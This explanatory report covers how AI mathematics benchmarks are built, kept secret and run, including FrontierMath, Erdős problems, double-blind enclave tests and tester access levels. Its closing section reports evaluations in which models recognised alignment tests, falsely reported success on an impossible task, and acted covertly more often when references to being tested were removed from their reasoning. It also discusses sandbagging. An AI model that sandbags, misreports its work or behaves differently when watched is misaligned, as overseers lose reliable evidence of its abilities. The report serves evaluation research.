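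Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The simplest example is the powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, with a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

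These five solutions do not amount to a score of 7%, because Astra's attempts differed in budget and set-up, some problems got more attempts than others, and the other four models got no extra attempts. Repetition alone can raise a score considerably. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, while the whole benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions.

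The repeated attempts are still useful evidence about the score. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried them, so its two points were probably not luck. It failed all 172 of its completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. It solved problems 548 and 571 on some attempts but not others, and a second benchmark run with a larger budget could easily have given it one or two more points.

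### Eighteen pages and 1.2 million lines

A model can find a correct argument and still fail a Lean test because it cannot formalise the argument in time. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, this was mainly because the proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

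This is an extreme case. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes formal proofs of other Erdős results that took between about 4,000 and 14,600 lines. Even so, formalising a proof often costs more than finding it. Binder roughly estimates that computing costs average $110 for solving a problem and $940 for formalising a solution, excluding a few extreme cases. The two averages come from different sets of problems, the first containing only nine, and the companies disclose little of the underlying data. If the estimates are even approximately right, a $300 budget would rule out many results that a model could discover for less, because formalising them would cost too much.

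FrontierMath Erdős therefore probably understates how many of the problems Astra could solve on paper. It may also favour problems with elementary solutions. Astra's argument for problem 74 is elementary, and its argument for problem 1 relies on linear algebra, a subject that Lean's library covers well. A proof that needed recent, specialised theorems would have used much more of the budget.

The format also gives no credit for some valuable results. For example, a model could show that one of the conjectures implies a famous unsolved problem, and mathematicians might then consider the matter closed for practical purposes.

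### What company announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described four shortcomings in the evidence that AI can do research mathematics. Companies leave out their failures, and they often do not disclose the number of attempts or the cost. It is also unclear how much mathematicians helped and how much of a solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

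FrontierMath Erdős deals with most of this through its fixed list, fixed budget and published harness. Because its problems are open, a model cannot copy a complete solution, but it can still combine known ideas. Bloom can confirm that a Lean proof is correct long before anyone knows how original it is.

OpenAI's releases improved in some of these respects during 2026. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. This time it said how many problems the model had attempted, about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

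That implies a success rate of about 9%. But Leech and colleagues count only 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, so the rate for full solutions is nearer 6%. They contrast the 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The gap shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of problems, and OpenAI chose them in both cases.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. The three-hour figure appears to cover only the attempts that produced a result. If failed attempts used as much computing, OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 32 hours for every problem on which it published something. The average is also a poor guide to the most important results. One of the papers proves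 that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, but OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure.

OpenAI disclosed less about human guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, mathematicians contributed little beyond choosing the problems. But OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check the statement for the rest. OpenAI also acknowledged that its papers need better citations, which makes it harder to judge how much they draw on earlier work. The model was not public, so no one could compare it with others under equal conditions.

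### Which of the October results Lean had checked

By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised to add more. Leech and colleagues write that, at that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This matters more for some results than for others. The statement about the zeta function takes only nine lines and uses the definition already in Lean's library, so a mistranslation is unlikely. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

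When a result had no Lean proof, readers had to find any mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one paper contained a sign error and the other two used a construction that depended on it. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error before publication. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

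Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found in the first few days. A mistake in one paper can also undermine others that build on it. The release includes a 62-page answer to the famous question of whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to trust or check all three.

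### When the problems stop being open

AI's record on open problems has changed quickly since Epoch tested Astra. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, going well beyond OpenAI's October result on the zeta function. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of maths papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Epoch's September judgment that AI breakthroughs on important problems were "still fairly uncommon" is out of date for the strongest internal models, although the 3% is still a fair result for Astra at $300 per problem.

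Binder's ranking also partly addresses the complaint about unreported failures. The list does not depend on what the companies chose to announce, so anyone can count how many of its problems remain unsolved. However, it does not show how often a company tried them or what the attempts cost.

Some of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős have also been solved. By 29 October, the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper listed solutions to 17 of the 68, many from OpenAI's release. Solutions from outside Epoch's benchmark runs do not count towards any model's score, but they create a risk of contamination. The training data of every model Epoch had tested by then ended before the solutions appeared, but later models may have been trained on them.

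Epoch can correct for this by excluding problems solved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For a model trained after October 2026, that would leave at most 51 problems. The two problems that account for Astra's 3% score would be excluded, so its score would drop to zero.

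## Who may see the questions and answers

Epoch can exclude an Erdős problem once somebody has published a solution, because the publication date is public. A leak of private questions inside a company leaves no such record. Testers cannot avoid the risk entirely, because they have to send the model their questions. For most frontier models, this means sending them to the developer's servers through an API, the connection that lets other programs use the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the questions arrive there in plain text.

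When a tester runs a model on the developer's servers, the developer has the questions and its own model's attempts. It doesn't have the reference answers, but if the model is usually right, the attempts are almost as useful. If anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a tester can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to the developer. Developers can also get questions by paying for them.

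### What OpenAI paid for

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath before OpenAI commissioned the main set of 300 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement, and asked for it before the benchmark launched in November 2024. OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3 in December, so the launch announcement omitted who had paid for the problems and who could read them.

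The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a contractor's online post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its technical report thanking OpenAI for its support but not mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

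In January 2025 the contractor complained publicly that Epoch had withheld information from contributors. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) takes its opening words from the AI sceptic Gary Marcus's description of how OpenAI presented o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was accurate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set.

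None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training, and a developer can also benefit from a test by running it on many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions on another leaderboard and published the top scorer. If 27 versions each had a true success rate of 50% on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, luck alone would put the best score up to about six percentage points too high on average.

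### Where Epoch's accounts differ

Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In a later clarification, Epoch said the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor but not to name it. But then the contract does not explain why many contributors did not know there was a sponsor.

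The accounts of the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu wrote as if an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set already existed, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. According to the clarification, Epoch was still finalising the 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive their statements but not their solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that Glazer had promised a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen, and that the agreement made such a test impossible.

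Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which OpenAI also funded, Epoch withholds the statements of some problems as well as their solutions. On its current FrontierMath page, Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details.

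### What a 50-problem holdout can detect

If a developer had trained on the solutions it could see, its model should do better on those problems than on the holdout set. Some difference will arise by chance. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems and an overall success rate *p*, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ).

With 250 visible problems, 50 held out and a score of 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7.7 points, so the usual 95% margin is about 15 points. Epoch could not tell a smaller gap from chance. Even if the visible solutions gave a model a 15-point advantage, Epoch would detect it only about half the time. That advantage would raise the score on all 300 problems by 12.5 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on these tiers. Withholding half of the 300 solutions would help only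 moderately, reducing the margin to about 11 points.

Epoch AI published such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro in spring 2026, using the private problems in version 1 of the benchmark.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI had the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro where Epoch withheld it | 42% | 55% |

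In Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Training on those solutions would produce a gap in that direction, but this one is well within the margin. On Tier 4, the model scored 30 points higher on the problems OpenAI had not received, solving 11 of 20 compared with 7 of the 28 OpenAI had. The formula gives a margin of about 28 points there, which would make the gap just significant, but it is unreliable for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, shows that chance would produce a result at least this unlikely about 7% of the time. Epoch accordingly calls neither difference statistically significant. An earlier Epoch AI result points the same way as the Tier 4 figures, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were held out.

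One group of problems may be harder than the other. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from other developers, which never had access. If those models showed the same gap, OpenAI's access would be an unlikely explanation.

Holding out only the solutions also gives less protection as models improve. OpenAI has every problem statement in Tiers 1–3, so its staff or its best model could solve the held-out problems and use the solutions for training. Scores on both groups would rise together, so comparing them would not reveal the training. In 2024, solving the problems would have taken specialists a lot of time, but models can now solve most of them.

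Tier 4's stricter split makes GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 more credible. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in June 2026, so if it has not shared any more with OpenAI, at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain, and Astra must have solved all or all but one of them. OpenAI's servers received the held-out problem statements whenever Epoch tested an earlier OpenAI model, but Epoch never supplied the solutions.

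The split also makes it unclear who ran that test. If OpenAI had only 28 of the original 48 problems, it could not have run all 41 on its own. Either it has gained access to more problems since the spring, or Epoch supplied at least part of the result. Epoch's own run produced the same score of 97.6%.

### Using each question once

First Proof uses each question only once, so it needs to keep its questions secret only briefly. For the first batch, the organisers published the questions alongside encrypted answers, then released the unencrypted answers about a week later. Encryption hid the answers from anyone working on the questions, and posting them in advance made it harder for the organisers to change an answer unnoticed. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can reuse the questions, but consider it an advantage that everybody can examine them.

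These questions had been on developers' servers before publication, however. The organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30 days. The organisers read the terms as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat longer once it has removed the link to the user, and Google to keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer has looked at it. Google and OpenAI later reported the best results on the batch. They could have seen the questions early through these chats, but not the human proofs.

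For the second batch, First Proof required zero data retention, which means that a model provider does not keep the questions sent to it. Problem authors could discuss candidate problems with an AI system only under this condition. In late April 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues tried the problems on several models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. They left out GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention. This made it harder to judge how difficult the problems were, and in the test itself GPT-5.5 Pro solved five of the ten problems that the weaker models had failed.

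A leak during the official runs would have mattered much less. First Proof ran the systems between 28 May and 1 June and published the problems, proofs and logs on 10 June, so a developer that kept the questions would have had an advantage for less than two weeks. The public models in the test were also already trained.

The main drawback of this method is that suitable questions are scarce. *First Proof* estimates that a typical mathematician may create and answer only a few a year. Every round needs ten new ones, along with authors willing to delay publishing their results. A private benchmark can test each new model on the same problems for years, which makes progress much easier to measure.

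### Semi-private questions and zero data retention

ARC Prize lies between these two approaches. It publishes some of its tasks and divides the rest into two groups. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each group contains 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize sends the "semi-private" tasks to companies' APIs to test frontier models. It reserves the fully private tasks for its own competition and lets very few people see them. The private tasks are less likely to leak, but ARC Prize cannot use them to test a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers.

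ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider and gives its sponsors no access to either group. It also turns off web search, because a model's search queries could reveal a task online. Epoch and First Proof have allowed searching in some of their tests, which creates another way questions could leak.

ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Between releases, it compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap also shrinks as scores approach 100%, so this check is most useful while models still fail many tasks.

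A tester usually cannot check whether a provider has deleted the test questions, so zero data retention is a promise, though a contract can make it binding. It reduces the risk of accidents, such as a stored question ending up in a later training set, but offers less protection against a provider willing to break the agreement.

A provider may also refuse to promise zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company uses the data for safety work.

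ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, and some other evaluators withheld their private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Epoch published FrontierMath scores for the model that month, so it either accepted the 30-day data retention or had a separate arrangement. The Decoder notes that ARC Prize eventually reported a score of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system that is supposed to give business customers the same privacy as zero data retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

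Both sides of this dispute had a reasonable case. A developer will find it harder to notice someone using its model for a cyberattack if it keeps no records, but a tester may have to replace questions that stay on the developer's servers for a month.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Testers could keep their questions private if developers gave them a copy of the model, but developers fear losing trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect neither side adequately and protect testers least. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it.

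The chip also uses a secret key, installed at the factory, to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Outsiders can compare this fingerprint with that of the program they expect. Trask and colleagues explain the principle with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes in two numbers, reports which is larger and then deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the fingerprint before sending in a balance.

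In a "double-blind" evaluation, the developer sends the model to an enclave and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Both sides must also approve each other's code, because malicious code could copy the questions or the model out of the enclave. If some of the code is secret, its owner can black out those parts while a tool confirms that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

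The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried an early version in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The test took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

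In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real confidential material from both the developer and the testers (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the testers could not see the model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

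The pilot fell short of the full scheme. Gemini depends on proprietary Google code that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that the testers could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is normally secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, although an accidental leak was much less likely than with an ordinary API.

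Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, so most of the expense is in legal agreements and code review. Model size is another obstacle. The pilot ran a small model on a single graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the scheme to the largest models, which need many chips working together. Web search would also be hard to allow because the enclave's security depends on restricting what leaves it. The scheme would therefore suit a FrontierMath run with only the Python tool better than a First Proof system that searches the literature.

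Hiding the questions can also make low scores more trustworthy. A developer might want its model to seem less capable on a test of dangerous skills, because a high score could delay the release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who never sees the questions cannot train the model to underperform on them. A model could still underperform if it recognised the general type of test.

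### Answers that could cause harm

A leaked answer about a pathogen could help somebody make a weapon, as well as spoil the test. Testers in hazardous subjects therefore restrict access even for people who have no model to train. MLCommons obtained its prompts, some of which concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, under strict non-disclosure agreements. It did not share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. In the pilot, AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the responses.

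Governments may hold information that they do not want to give an AI company. The 2024 trial was a rehearsal for this situation, using the biology questions in place of secret material on biological weapons. An ordinary API is poorly suited to such a test because the most sensitive questions could stay on the company's servers the longest. Anthropic can keep a prompt for longer than 30 days if it becomes part of a safety investigation, and detailed questions about dangerous pathogens are among the most likely to start one.

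The simplest precaution is to leave out the most dangerous material, as SecureBio did with its virology test. This makes the questions safer to send to many developers, but the test then measures less of the knowledge that would do the most damage. Restricting who may read the questions allows the test to include that material but leaves fewer specialists to check the answers.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot find

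FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, so outside mathematicians had little chance of finding the errors that affected 42% of the original set. OpenAI was the only developer with access, which may have given it an advantage over its competitors, but its findings prompted Epoch's audit and so helped to correct the test for all of them.

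A builder can reduce this drawback by publishing a test set once it no longer separates the best models, since secrecy then protects little. Specialists could then check the answers and reassess the scores that depended on them. FrontierMath's easier tiers are close to that point, but Epoch would need OpenAI's consent to publish the commissioned problems.

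## What access to the model testers receive

OpenAI controls who may read most of FrontierMath's problems because it paid for them. Every developer similarly controls access to its models, which limits what an outside test can establish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can give testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. Most of their analysis of dangerous capability tests also applies to mathematics and science tests.

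### What a developer can provide

| Access | What it helps a tester find out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How well the product works for an ordinary user | Safeguards and usage limits can hide what the model can do |
| A pre-release version | What the model can do before the public has it | The released version may differ |
| A version without safeguards | Whether a failure reflects inability or refusal | Dangerous in the wrong hands |
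| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while it works) | How the model reached its answer, and whether it suspected a test | The text may omit things that influenced the answer |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning (further training on the tester's examples) | How likely the model was to give another answer, and whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Can reveal details of the model's design |
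| Activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it runs) | Whether the model registers something that it does not write down | Hard to interpret, and they can help someone copy the model |
| Training information | Whether the model has met the questions before | Commercially sensitive |
| Time and computing credit | Whether failures persist after more attempts with better tools | Expensive, and can delay a release |

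Testers need the right version of the model as well as the right kind of access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. In six hours, its experts developed a method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it sent for the retest had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards, according to OpenAI's safety report.

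Developers can share some information without handing over documents. OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals no trade secrets, but the tester has to trust that it is true.

Time is often the main limit on testers' access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

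A fixed mathematics benchmark is better suited to a short period of access, provided the developer allows many attempts at once. FrontierMath Erdős permits up to 72 hours of work on each of its 68 problems. Attempting them one after another could take 204 days, so a tester with one week would have to run 34 attempts at a time. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000, and its announcement does not say who paid or on what terms OpenAI provided the model.

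### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort what testers can receive into three access levels (ALs). AL1 is "black-box" access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs. It also includes reasoning traces, versions of the model without safeguards, snapshots from different stages of training, and basic information such as the developer's standing instructions to the model. AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. AL3, or "white-box" access, adds activations, the developer's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

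They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code asks the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. It names three standards that could count as appropriate, which the researchers match to their levels: "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3. The mapping is their own reading, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply with the Code.

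In practice, developers have fallen short even of AL1, which includes at least 20 business days for testing. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given testers more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, they also knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

### A mathematics score at two levels

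Testers can check OpenAI's claim that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 with AL1 access alone, without looking inside the model. They can send Astra the 41 private problems and compare its answers with the reference answers. If 40 match, the score is right. Epoch got this result in its own run.

The reasoning traces included in AL1 help testers see how Astra found its answers, which the score does not show. On Epoch's sample problem about a degree-19 polynomial, for example, a trace could show whether a model had proved that only one polynomial qualifies or had just recalled a likely candidate and computed its value. Traces are weaker evidence about contamination, because a model trained on an answer can still write out a plausible derivation.

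AL2 makes a more direct check possible. Suppose that the answer to a private problem is a 25-digit number. The tester asks for the number immediately, without any reasoning, then supplies the correct answer piece by piece and reads the probability the model gives to each next piece. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

*P*(answer) = *P*(piece 1) × *P*(piece 2, given piece 1) × …

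A model that was not trained on the number and has no room to calculate it has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of guessing it. If a model gives the full answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the number was almost certainly in its training data.

With AL1 access, the tester could only ask repeatedly and wait for the number to appear. If its probability on each attempt is *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

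1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a particular number on each attempt, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with access to token probabilities can read that 1 in 1,000 chance from a single pass through the model.

A low probability would not rule out that the model had seen a leaked solution, because it might have learned the method without retaining the digits. The most extensive disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes controlled searches of the training data. These could find the solution itself, though a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

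Deeper access matters more when a score is low. If Astra had solved only four problems, a tester with AL1 access would have found it hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability, had a poor harness or was underperforming on purpose. At AL2, the tester could fine-tune the model on similar problems. A sharp improvement after a few examples would suggest the model already had the ability.

### The security objections

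Developers have good reasons to be cautious about sharing a model's weights. The weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Even limited access carries risks. Someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

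Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each type of access would contribute to each threat. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table gives most of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none.

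| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use in real-world attacks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
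| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access. Asking a model questions and seeing its outputs is among the least risky overall, despite the "high" rating for bypassing safeguards. Once a model is public, any customer can try to bypass its safeguards, so an approved tester adds little risk.

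The ratings rest largely on expert judgment and do not measure how often testers cause harm. Most of the incidents cited to support them did not involve outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence accumulates.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. A developer can guard against theft by keeping the weights in a secure enclave or another environment from which nobody can export files, and by logging each session. Contracts can require testers to destroy their data afterwards. Login credentials should expire automatically, because an intruder could use any that still work after the test. They also suggest screening testers' staff and assessing their security before granting access. A specialist institute could probably meet these conditions, but a small group of university mathematicians would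 find them a heavy burden.

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' three access levels but place raw reasoning traces in AL2 instead of AL1. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "AL1 access" alone whether a tester could read the model's reasoning.

### Public models or unreleased ones

The second batch of First Proof was open only to models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026 and harnesses built on them. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that the aim was to inform people about systems they can use themselves. The project also publishes the harnesses' code and logs so that others can repeat the runs. Rerunning ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would cost about $117, provided OpenAI still offers that version. Repeating the grading would be much harder because it took thirty referees.

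The organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Nature reported that this decision excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that OpenAI was the only big company to take part. Aletheia had been among the strongest systems in the first batch, so the more rigorous test covered a weaker set of models.

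For FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, Epoch ran Astra before the model's release. It published Astra's score of 3% on 1 September 2026. A week later, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the model's release and OpenAI's statement that Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems. From the start, readers could therefore compare the successes OpenAI chose to report with a success rate measured by an outside organisation.

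Others can still repeat a pre-release test once the model is public. Epoch published its harness and its problems, so anyone who can afford the computing can run the same test on the released Astra. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the model might have changed between the test and the release. Outsiders cannot check the score of a model that is never released.

That is a serious gap, because companies' best mathematical results often come from unreleased models. Howlett notes that in First Proof's first batch, companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced its ten results in August. Thomas Bloom called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but Epoch did not publish the model's success rate on a fixed list of problems until a month later. OpenAI's October papers also came from an unreleased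 model, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A test limited to public models measures what mathematicians can use, and gives only a lower bound on what AI can do at the time. Pre-release tests come closer to the frontier, but they usually cover models that a company is about to sell. Outsiders could measure the frontier itself only if companies let them run a fixed set of problems on internal models, with the same harness and spending limit as for public ones. First Proof's organisers would still have reason to report those scores separately, because nobody else could repeat the runs and outsiders would find it hard to confirm which model had produced the answers.

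### When a normal score is not enough

The case for reasoning traces is clearest in tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 for this by putting it in a situation where a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model could help avoid those outcomes by giving wrong answers.

GPT-5.5 showed no sign of sandbagging in Apollo's tests. On one task, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also scored 100% on both versions of a second task. Every OpenAI model Apollo had tested before had sandbagged at least once in this group of tests.

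The reasoning traces made the result less reassuring by revealing a possible problem that the scores alone would not have shown. On the task with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the incentive contained moderate or strong signs that the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, compared with 0% of the samples without the incentive. In some traces, the model explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception test. It may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it recognised the test.

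The traces also provide some reassurance. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all of these came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model answered about 99.2% of the questions in that group correctly. It therefore performed normally even when it did not write that it suspected a test. This argument assumes that the traces reveal the model's suspicions, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

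The 52% applies only to that task. Across all of Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed such awareness, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. When given an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

An evaluator who can edit a model's reasoning traces can test whether references to being tested change its behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages from o3's reasoning that mentioned it might be in a test. The share of samples in which o3 acted covertly, for example by concealing important information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages instead, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. For o3, at least, these passages reduced covert action, so a test that prompted them would have understated how often the model acted covertly.

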